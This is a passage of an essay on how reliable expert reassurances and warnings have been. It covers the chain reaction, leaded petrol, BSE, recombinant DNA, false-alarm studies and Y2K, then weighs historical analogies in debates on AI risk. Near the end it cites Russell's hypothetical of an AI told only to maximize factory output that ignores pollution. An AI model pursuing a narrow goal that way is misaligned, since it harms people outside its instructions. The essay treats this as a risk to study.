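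After finishing the review, Frisch wondered what would happen in pure uranium-235. He and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist at Birmingham, had an answer by March 1940. Fast neutrons would split uranium-235 without a moderator, so the number of neutrons would grow by the same factor every four billionths of a second, 25,000 times as fast as with a moderator. Much of the energy would come out before the metal could expand. They calculated that a 600-gram sphere would be just large enough to sustain the reaction, and that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite.

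The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times the memorandum's figure of 600 grams. The error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, and the memorandum revived a British effort that was close to being abandoned. Its conclusion that a bomb was feasible still held, because a rich country could separate 50 kilograms too. The arguments against a slow-neutron bomb contained no comparable numerical error. They were poor grounds for reassurance because they did not cover pure uranium-235, much as the designers of Castle Bravo left out the reactions of lithium-7.

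### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

In May 1940, two months after the memorandum, *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which told readers they need not fear a uranium explosion. Harrington (1940), a staff writer, was answering a public worry that experiments at Columbia might blow up New York, which is different from the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The article relied on an experiment by Joliot's group in Paris.

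The French physicists put a large mass of uranium under water with a source of neutrons and measured the neutrons to see whether fission produced more of them than the materials absorbed. Fission released neutrons that split other nuclei, but each round of fission was smaller than the one before, so the reaction died out.

The result depended on whether each fission caused, on average, more than one further fission. With an average of 0.9, a single fission would lead to about nine more before the reaction stopped. With an average of 1.1, it would lead to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth round alone, and the number would keep growing. These figures are illustrative, but a modest change in the materials can reverse the outcome in this way.

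The French group warned that their conclusion might hold only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported the warning but attributed it to French and scientific caution, and added that most scientists thought the conclusion "very likely true in general". This is the pattern MacKenzie described, in which people one step away from the research are more certain of its findings than those who did it.

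The caution was justified, because ordinary water slows neutrons but also absorbs too many of them. Fermi and Szilard had believed in 1939 that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek showed them they were wrong. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorb far fewer neutrons. Fermi used graphite and natural uranium in the first reactor, which ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. For a bomb, physicists avoided the problem by using nearly pure uranium-235, or plutonium, without a moderator.

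Readers in May 1940 could not have learned most of this. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, and they kept the figure secret at the request of Columbia's George Pegram. Szilard was withholding a paper in which he found a strong possibility of making a reactor work, and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum was also secret. The published evidence was therefore more reassuring than the evidence as a whole. The effect on outsiders was the same as when a company hides its failed tests, though the physicists' motive was very different.

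Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Probing the Improbable* with Ord and Hillerbrand and has claims about AI in mind, uses the article to ask when a negative experiment supports safety. Sandberg's *Don’t Worry* gives three conditions:

- Nobody can change the conditions of the experiment.
- The result can be smoothly extrapolated to other conditions.
- The thing that the experiment shows to be impossible is relevant to the risk.

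Sandberg presents these as alternatives, but the argument always seems to need the last condition, plus one of the other two. The French experiment was relevant, since uranium can't destroy a city if its chain reaction dies out. But engineers could change the moderator and the uranium, and the result could not be extrapolated past the threshold. A proof that a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb may hold under all conditions, but it is irrelevant to someone worried about a leak of radioactive gas.

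### Mistakes without a commercial motive

Expert reassurance can be wrong even when the experts have no financial motive to give it. Most of the physicists who doubted the chain reaction worked for universities or governments and had no evident commercial stake in easing worries about uranium. Joliot's group came closest to having one, because they hoped to develop industrial nuclear power and feared losing funding if rivals published first.

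Badash and colleagues say the general failure occurred because physicists reasoned from the processes they knew. In forty years of experiments, physicists had seen atoms lose only small pieces, so they thought about how to make those reactions more efficient and did not expect a nucleus to break in half. An expert's experience can be a poor guide when the danger depends on something nobody has yet discovered, and even an honest expert cannot list such unknowns.

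Some doubters had other kinds of stake in the question. Rutherford thought that loose talk about the dangers of science hindered its progress. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, said that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork", and worried about public support for research. Victor Weisskopf, a refugee physicist who helped Szilard, recalled that many physicists had hoped fission would release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. These motives are harder for an outsider to discover than a shareholding, and nobody can say how much they affected anyone's judgement.

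Szilard, who was giving the warning, also held the patents. British physicists suspected that he was after money, which offended their belief that science should be disinterested. Anyone who discounted the speaker with the most visible financial interest would therefore have discounted the one who was right. A closer look would have helped, because Szilard assigned the secret patent to the Admiralty without payment, which he would not have done if he had hoped to get rich from it.

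### Do these cases show that experts are unreliable?

Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky, in an essay on AI, cite Rutherford, Fermi and early doubts about aeroplanes as evidence against trusting experts' confident denials. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agrees with their conclusion but argues that the cases support it less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest.

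Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech. As Aird points out, Ord also writes in a footnote that the timing is disputed and that Rutherford's pessimism provoked Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. Rutherford may also have been concealing his real view, which further weakens the example, at least as evidence about experts who have no such motive. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may have been well calibrated. Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction that men would not fly for fifty years comes from a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered or embellished the prediction, or made it out of frustration.

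Yudkowsky also says that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird suspects that more people expected them than this implies. Newspaper coverage in 1939 partly supports Aird, because uranium bombs were discussed so widely that, in Badash and colleagues' view, any literate person could have known they were conceivable. But someone could easily know that such a weapon was conceivable without expecting it within six years.

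Readers defended Ord and Yudkowsky in the comments on the post. One argued that Rutherford's dismissal is an even better example of unpredictability if it caused the discovery, since he could hardly have expected that. Aird partly conceded the point. Another said that a sound estimate in misleading words does as much harm as a bad estimate, because if experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent, nobody can judge from their public statements whether a technology is close. Aird replied that listeners can ask for a number, as Rabi did, but accepted that experts often have reasons not to give one. A third reader objected that people can find an excuse for almost any failed forecast, and doubted that these cases were any less clear than the average twentieth-century expert prediction.

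Aird's most important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably looked for failed forecasts or remembered the ones that suited their argument. Anyone who searches through thousands of forecasts will find four striking failures whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding four is almost no evidence of how often experts fail. Four failures in a random sample of four would be strong evidence, because they would be nearly 100 million times as likely if experts were right 1% of the time as if they were right 99% of the time.

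Daniel Kokotajlo replied that hand-picked cases can still be informative if they come from a small set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both surprised almost the whole world, then at least 2% of important advances came as a surprise. Aird called this a good point. But that percentage measures how often technologies that arrived were a surprise, while someone judging a reassurance needs to know how often technologies that experts dismissed later arrived. If experts had dismissed 200 technologies and only those two arrived, they would have been right 99% of the time, but if they had dismissed only four, they would have been right half the time.

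Ord's own conclusion doesn't depend on how often eminent scientists' confident denials turn out to be wrong. He accepts that these denials are grounds for doubting that a technology will arrive, but warns people not to stake their lives on that doubt. A few clear failures are enough to show that a technology can arrive despite such denials, and how much certainty people need depends on what they would lose. Rabi, for example, objected to Fermi's ten per cent without claiming that the figure was wrong.

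## How often reassurances and warnings have been wrong

Aird's point about hand-picked cases applies to false alarms as much as to false reassurances. People who distrust reassurances often cite leaded petrol, and people who distrust warnings cite the year 2000 computer bug, but neither example shows how often experts are wrong.

### What a track record requires

A researcher measuring a track record has to decide which cases count, a set called the reference class, before looking at how they ended. This means choosing which experts and kinds of claim to include, what counts as harm, and how long to wait for the harm to appear. For example, someone who counted in 1950 would probably have recorded the reassurances about leaded petrol as correct.

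Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are harmful, and experts as reliable as the inspector have judged them all. He would get these results:

| | Harmful technologies | Harmless technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reassured people | 20 false reassurances | 855 true reassurances |
| Experts warned people | 80 true warnings | 45 false alarms |

A critic of experts could write a whole book about the 20 false reassurances, as could a critic of regulation about the 45 false alarms. Neither would have much to say about the 855 true reassurances, because few people write about products that turned out to be harmless, such as a safe food colouring. Histories can also leave out true warnings, since people who heed a warning may prevent the disaster that would have made it famous.

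In this example, 2% of the reassurances are wrong, compared with 36% of the warnings, although the same experts gave both. Most of the technologies are harmless, so even a low rate of error about them produces many false alarms. To get the likelihood ratio, a listener has to compare the columns, which show that experts reassured people about 20% of the harmful technologies and 95% of the harmless ones.

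### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *A 'Gift of God'?* how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that there were no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

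General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the question. In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, gained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. That October, tetraethyl lead poisoned 40 of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and five of them died. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that its animal experiments had found no danger to the public. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that critics objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

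Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, though he had recently taken a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning. The demonstration did not test whether small amounts of lead from exhausts would harm people over many years, even though his willingness to risk his own health made it look credible. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. This was also weak evidence, because a slow poison would have caused few recognizable cases in that time.

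At the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May 1925, an Ethyl representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this rule put the burden of proof on the critics. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted the opposite rule, that nobody should sell such a substance until it had been proved harmless. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

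Ethyl suspended sales while a government committee studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. After seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged the government to pay for further research, which the government never did. Needleman and Gee write that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of the additive for the next forty years, and that Kehoe ran a laboratory the industry had built for him.

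Kehoe's promise was worth much less than it seemed, because the companies would act only on proof and scientists they paid were almost the only people looking for it. One of Kehoe's early studies compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful, although the second group had probably breathed the fumes too. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times as much lead as before the industrial revolution.

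Lead damages children's brains, and researchers have found no safe level of exposure for them. By the mid-1970s, American cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports a United Nations estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

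### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease in cattle. A government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, mainly because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for two centuries without apparent harm. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Later that year the government banned the riskiest offal, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food.

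Ministers and officials then told the public that beef was safe. The agriculture ministry had a stake in this because it was responsible for supporting farmers as well as protecting consumers. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The gesture was evidence that he believed what he said, but he knew no more than his advisers about whether the disease could infect people. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

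A public inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease), led by the judge Nicholas Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the British government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and said that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. It also found that nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the precautions. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. The claim that beef was safe depended on removing that tissue, and the reassurance gave workers less reason to remove it carefully.

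Some of the warnings were wrong as well. In 1990 the microbiologist Richard Lacey said that Britain might lose a generation, and in 2000 a team of epidemiologists could not rule out 136,000 cases. In an article on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance, a group that campaigns against what it sees as excessive precaution, accepts that the deaths were avoidable but points out that credible projections had been far higher. Lacey was right that people could catch the disease but, so far, very wrong about how many would. His warning would count as a complete success if we recorded only whether the disease was harmful or harmless.

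### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards.

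About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976.

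The worry then subsided. In 1979 government researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Officials relaxed the rules in stages, and since 1982 people with diabetes have injected insulin made by modified bacteria. Laboratories have carried out such experiments for half a century without causing a known epidemic. Because officials had removed many of the original precautions, this record is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were never very dangerous, but it isn't evidence about the experiments that scientists continued to avoid.

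The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 knew the subject well, and they warned against their own interest, since they were delaying their own research. They may also have hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it. James Watson, who signed their letter, later regretted it. But the biologists wrote only that the experiments might be hazardous and that someone should find out, which was reasonable at the time, so the letter was a false alarm only if readers took it as a prediction of disaster.

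### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation say that governments often act on dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

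| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize and the 1976 swine flu. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label in 1977, but scientists now generally agree that it does not cause the cancer in people.

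The swine flu case began when a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. Officials stopped the programme after 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The flu never returned. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew. The 1957 pandemic had killed 70,000 people in the country and cost it about $7 billion, so a 2% chance of preventing a similar financial loss would have justified the programme's planned cost. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, which would have avoided most of the harm, but the committee never properly discussed this.

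Hansen and Tickner show that the critics' lists of false alarms were unreliable, since they included the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming and the link between passive smoking and lung cancer. But the finding that only 4 of the 88 alleged false alarms were genuine depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner sorted them. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the study called highly uncertain risks "real". That version, for example, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified.

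Hansen and Tickner's discussion of acid rain supports Cox's general complaint. They call acid rain a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the government assessment they cite found no known harm to most forests. By this standard, a greatly exaggerated warning doesn't count as a false alarm if there was some harm.

The largest group, the 32 "uncertain" cases, is also a problem because many harmless products could stay in it indefinitely. Proof that something is harmless is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If half of the 32 cases were harmless and regulators had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

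The Scientific Alliance objects that Hansen and Tickner left out scares on which regulators never acted. One was the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner left these scares out because they were studying regulation, but someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong should count the vaccine claim. The 11 scares they left out for this reason also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, so not all of them were false warnings.

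Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. Their study can't support this because they drew their cases from critics' lists of false alarms, while the agency's earlier volume had collected ignored dangers. We can learn little about how common either mistake is by comparing the two collections. BSE appears in both. The earlier volume treats it as a neglected danger, and the later one lists it as an alleged false alarm on which the evidence is still uncertain.

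Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better sample. He took 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed in a 1977 book. Lawless chose the cases because they had been controversial, before the truth about many of them was clear. Mazur asked a generation later which warnings had been right. According to a review in *Resources* of Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, the true share of valid warnings could be from about 40% to 75%.

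Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was right. If somebody offered a reassurance in each of the 31 controversies, the reassurances were wrong in 18. That rate would greatly overstate how often reassurances fail in general, because the sample leaves out products that experts called safe and nobody attacked.

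### Forecasts for the year 2000

Forecasts of new inventions are easier to collect, because some authors published long lists of them. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The engineer Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included widespread use of computers in business, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation.

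Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, which would make them extremely overconfident, but he admits that the book is ambiguous. Many of the forecasts were vague, and the judges differed greatly in how many they accepted. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so it is impossible to say whether 45% was a good score. A forecaster who scores 90% by predicting only obvious things may be less useful than one who scores 30% on surprising predictions.

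The result suggests that Kahn and Wiener expected too much progress, which is some reason to doubt confident claims that a technology will arrive soon. But it doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they say that a technology will not arrive. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities, such as interstellar travel, that they did not expect by 2000. They were right about interstellar travel but deserve little credit for it. In a wider search published in 2019, Muehlhauser found few long-range forecasts that were precise enough to score and came with a stated probability.

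Even perfect records could mislead people who rely on them. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who were trying to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin repeatedly and could see how well all the others had predicted past tosses. When the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those of colleagues with the best records, the community became less accurate, and its most respected members were less likely to be its most accurate. The scientists had settled too early on the opinions of a few. Unlike the agents in Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulation, they saw only the next toss and never learned how often the coin really lands heads.

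### The year 2000 bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong. One of the worst failures was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

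When New Year 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger of the Y2K bug, while the programmers said that their repairs had worked. The quiet New Year could not settle the matter. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would have caused a disaster without repairs. If a quiet New Year was 90% likely after repairs to a dangerous bug and 99% likely with a harmless one, her estimate should have fallen only to 48%.

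Organizations that made few repairs provide much better evidence. If a dangerous bug would have left them only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, the same observer should have lowered her credence that the bug was dangerous to 17% when they came through unharmed. Italy and Russia had prepared far less than the United States and Britain but had few serious problems, which suggests that the most frightening predictions were wrong. But those countries also depended less on old computer systems, and they had some protection because they used software that foreign companies had already repaired.

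The most direct evidence about the Y2K warnings comes from tests run before 2000. Engineers could set a system's clock forward, see whether it failed, and judge what harm the failure would have done. A bank that found its program miscalculating every loan had averted a real loss, but a factory that replaced a machine without testing it may have wasted its money. The warnings covered millions of separate programs, and many of them were not faulty, so a fair count would have to score the warnings program by program.

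## Arguments from earlier technologies to AI

Most people who argue about AI from history pick one earlier technology and reason from what happened to it, rather than counting cases. Worried people often pick the nuclear chain reaction, while calm people pick jet aircraft, railways or electricity. Anyone can look up the history and check the comparison, so the speaker's honesty matters less than it does for reassurance given without an argument. But a personal stake can still influence which technology the speaker picks.

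### How an argument by analogy works

*analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. Philosophers call cigarettes the source of this analogy and AI its target. The argument works only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which ways matter.

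The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains how the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show how the two cases resemble each other, and the columns show how the features of each case are connected, such as which of them cause others. Governments regulate cigarettes because researchers showed that smoking causes cancer. Someone who argues that AI should be regulated for the same reason needs comparable evidence about AI, or a reason to regulate it without such evidence.

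Hesse required the connection in the source to be causal. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks this is too strict because it would rule out analogies in mathematics. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and a reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A known difference that breaks the connection is a critical disanalogy. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. The total amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, and the comparison failed by Hesse's standard when physicists discovered that this isn't true of heat.

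Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines, but the fact that white swans gather in groups is no reason to think that equal lines do. A closer resemblance can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. This argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though the planet was warmer then and less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

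### The chain reaction as a warning

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) compared belief in superintelligent machines to a religion, with a supreme being who will soon arrive and an elite that profits from the faith, as priests once did. The comparison is about the believers, so it is weak evidence about the machines. A vaccine, for example, could work even if people awaited it with religious fervour.

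Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, joined the discussion of Lanier's essay with a short piece called "Myths and Moonshine". He retold the story of Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea to show how quickly someone can overturn an expert's verdict of impossibility. In Hesse's form, the argument looks like this:

| Nuclear energy in the 1930s | AI |
|---|---|
| Eminent physicists doubted that anyone would release it | Eminent researchers doubt that anyone will build dangerously powerful AI |
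| They reasoned from the reactions they knew | They reason from the systems they know |
| An unforeseen discovery proved the doubters wrong | An unforeseen discovery may prove these doubters wrong |

The connection in the left-hand column is real, because experience of known reactions was a poor guide to fission. However, Russell exaggerated the speed when he wrote that a breakthrough may come within hours of being declared impossible. Szilard may have had his idea a day after Rutherford's speech, but the first reactor ran more than nine years later.

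Russell said that the story didn't prove AI would end the world, and that people needed only a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. He then offered one that doesn't depend on nuclear history: a machine whose goal leaves out something people care about may push that thing to an extreme. An AI told only to maximize a factory's output, for example, would have no reason to limit pollution.

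Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same history more ambitiously, as a warning about distinguished scientists who dismiss a real danger. But physicists in 1939 disagreed mainly about whether a bomb would work, and it was obvious that a working bomb could kill people. With AI, someone can accept that very powerful systems are coming and still think that people will be able to control them. The chain reaction is a good reply to people who say that such systems can't be built, or won't be for a long time, but it is hardly a reply to those who expect the systems to work and think serious harm is improbable.

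Once physicists learned of fission, they knew they had to measure how many neutrons it released. AI researchers have no agreed measurement that would settle whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Jets, Mars and railway passengers

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to people who wanted to work out urgently how to control AI smarter than humans. He compared them to someone in 1925 demanding safe aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made jet airliners safe before the jet engine existed, and that engineers later made them safe through decades of careful refinement.

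LeCun was right that engineers learn a lot about safety from working on the actual machine, but they learned some of it from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed their designs. Learning this way requires each failure to be small enough that other people survive to fix the cause. People who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that every AI failure would be that small, so the comparison with aircraft assumes the point in dispute.

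Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, and if settlers ever arrived, they could see their numbers growing slowly and act in time. AI developers, however, may discover what a system can do only after training it. Russell later replied that the AI industry was more like people planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe.

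Other people point to past panics, such as Victorian newspaper stories of "railway madness", in which the noise and motion of a train supposedly drove passengers insane. If people fear any technology that is new to them, their fear is equally likely whether the technology is harmful or not, so it is no evidence of danger. Many fears about AI may be of this kind. But some of the people who warn about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, helped invent the methods behind it. Unfamiliarity can't explain their worry, although they could be wrong for other reasons.

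Railways are also an odd example of a harmless technology. In 1889 part of an excursion train rolled back down a hill near Armagh in Ireland and hit another train, killing about 80 people. Parliament then required railway companies to fit brakes that worked automatically along the whole length of a passenger train. People who want AI safety laws can therefore cite Armagh, just as those who want to play down the danger of AI can cite railway madness.

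### Electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and contrast this with treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and told readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood that view.

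Electricity matters to this argument because it changed the economy slowly. Factory owners began buying electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little until the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. If businesses need as long to reorganize around AI, governments and workers will have time to adapt, however quickly AI improves.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They don't think people should treat this delay as fixed, so they want to study whether regulators could make trials faster. They criticize AI executives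 for assuming that superintelligence would remove such obstacles, and note that some of the industry's strongest critics do too.

Kapoor and his co-authors don't claim that AI is safe. They favour a broad range of defences, call society's resilience the most neglected of them, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their essay announces a new research organization, STABL, founded on this outlook, so they too have a stake in being right.

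The obstacles that slow down benefits may not slow down harm, which weakens the comparison. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a medicine, but a terrorist who used AI to design a poison would not have to. An accident inside an AI company could also happen before most businesses had adopted the system. And AI may do some of the reorganizing itself, whereas people took decades to redesign factories around electric motors.

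### Which comparisons assumed that powerful AI was distant

Ng's comparison depended entirely on powerful AI being far off, because overpopulation on Mars is a silly worry only while Mars is empty or nearly so. LeCun's depended partly on the same assumption. He assumed that nobody yet knew how to build the machine in question, but his claim that engineers make machines safe by refining them could be true at any date. The argument from railway madness makes no assumption about timing. The comparison with electricity doesn't require powerful AI to be far off either, since it concerns what happens after someone has built it.

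As of late 2026, it is no longer safe to assume that the risks of advanced AI are too distant to worry about. Kapoor and colleagues, who distrust predictions of explosive progress, report that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, though they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which suggests that this limitation may not last long enough to justify ignoring the risks.

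LeCun could answer that language models are the wrong design, as he has long argued, and that nobody has invented the equivalent of the jet engine. He may be right about the design, but that would justify delaying precautions only if the right design were also a long way off, and rapid progress makes that less certain. Lanier said in 2014 that travellers who are speeding up can't know they will arrive soon unless they know the terrain. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a late arrival.

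Progress in AI can raise someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe even if her opinion of AI's dangers stays the same. Suppose that in 2015 she thought there was a 10% chance that someone would build superhuman AI within twenty years, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they did. Her estimate of the overall risk was then 0.5%. If she now thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be built, her estimate rises to 3%.

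Progress in AI also makes the story of Rutherford and Szilard less useful to people worried about AI. Fewer people now need convincing that powerful AI is possible, and Rutherford's mistake about whether a technology was possible is weak evidence about whether anyone can control one.

### What an analogy can prove

An analogy can disprove a universal claim and is often good for suggesting a mechanism to look for, but it can't set a probability by itself.

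People who point to an eminent person who isn't worried often imply that the leading experts would know about any real danger. One counterexample, such as Bohr's doubts about nuclear energy in 1936, is enough to disprove this. Similarly, the fear of railway madness disproves the claim that any fear reported by enough newspapers must have some basis.

Bohr's mistake disproves only the universal claim that leading experts always know. A sensible opponent will fall back on the claim that they usually know, which is compatible with his mistake. This concession matters because anyone who makes it has to consider how often experts are wrong, and whether this is the kind of question they get wrong.

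Scientists have a good record of using analogy to suggest mechanisms. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. He knew of only one other drug that did this, morphine, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. The resemblance gave him a reason to test for pain relief, and most of the evidence that meperidine relieves pain came from those tests, first on animals and then on people.

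Yudkowsky has also used the chain reaction this way, comparing it with AI that improves AI. Like a nuclear reaction, that process could either keep growing or die out. Suppose an AI system makes research somewhat faster, which leads to a better system, which makes research faster again. If each gain is half as large as the one before, the gains add up to only twice the first. If each is larger than the one before, progress keeps accelerating until something limits it. Researchers can therefore measure how large each gain is relative to the one before. The comparison may fail because discoveries may get harder to make, while each uranium nucleus is as easy to split as the last.

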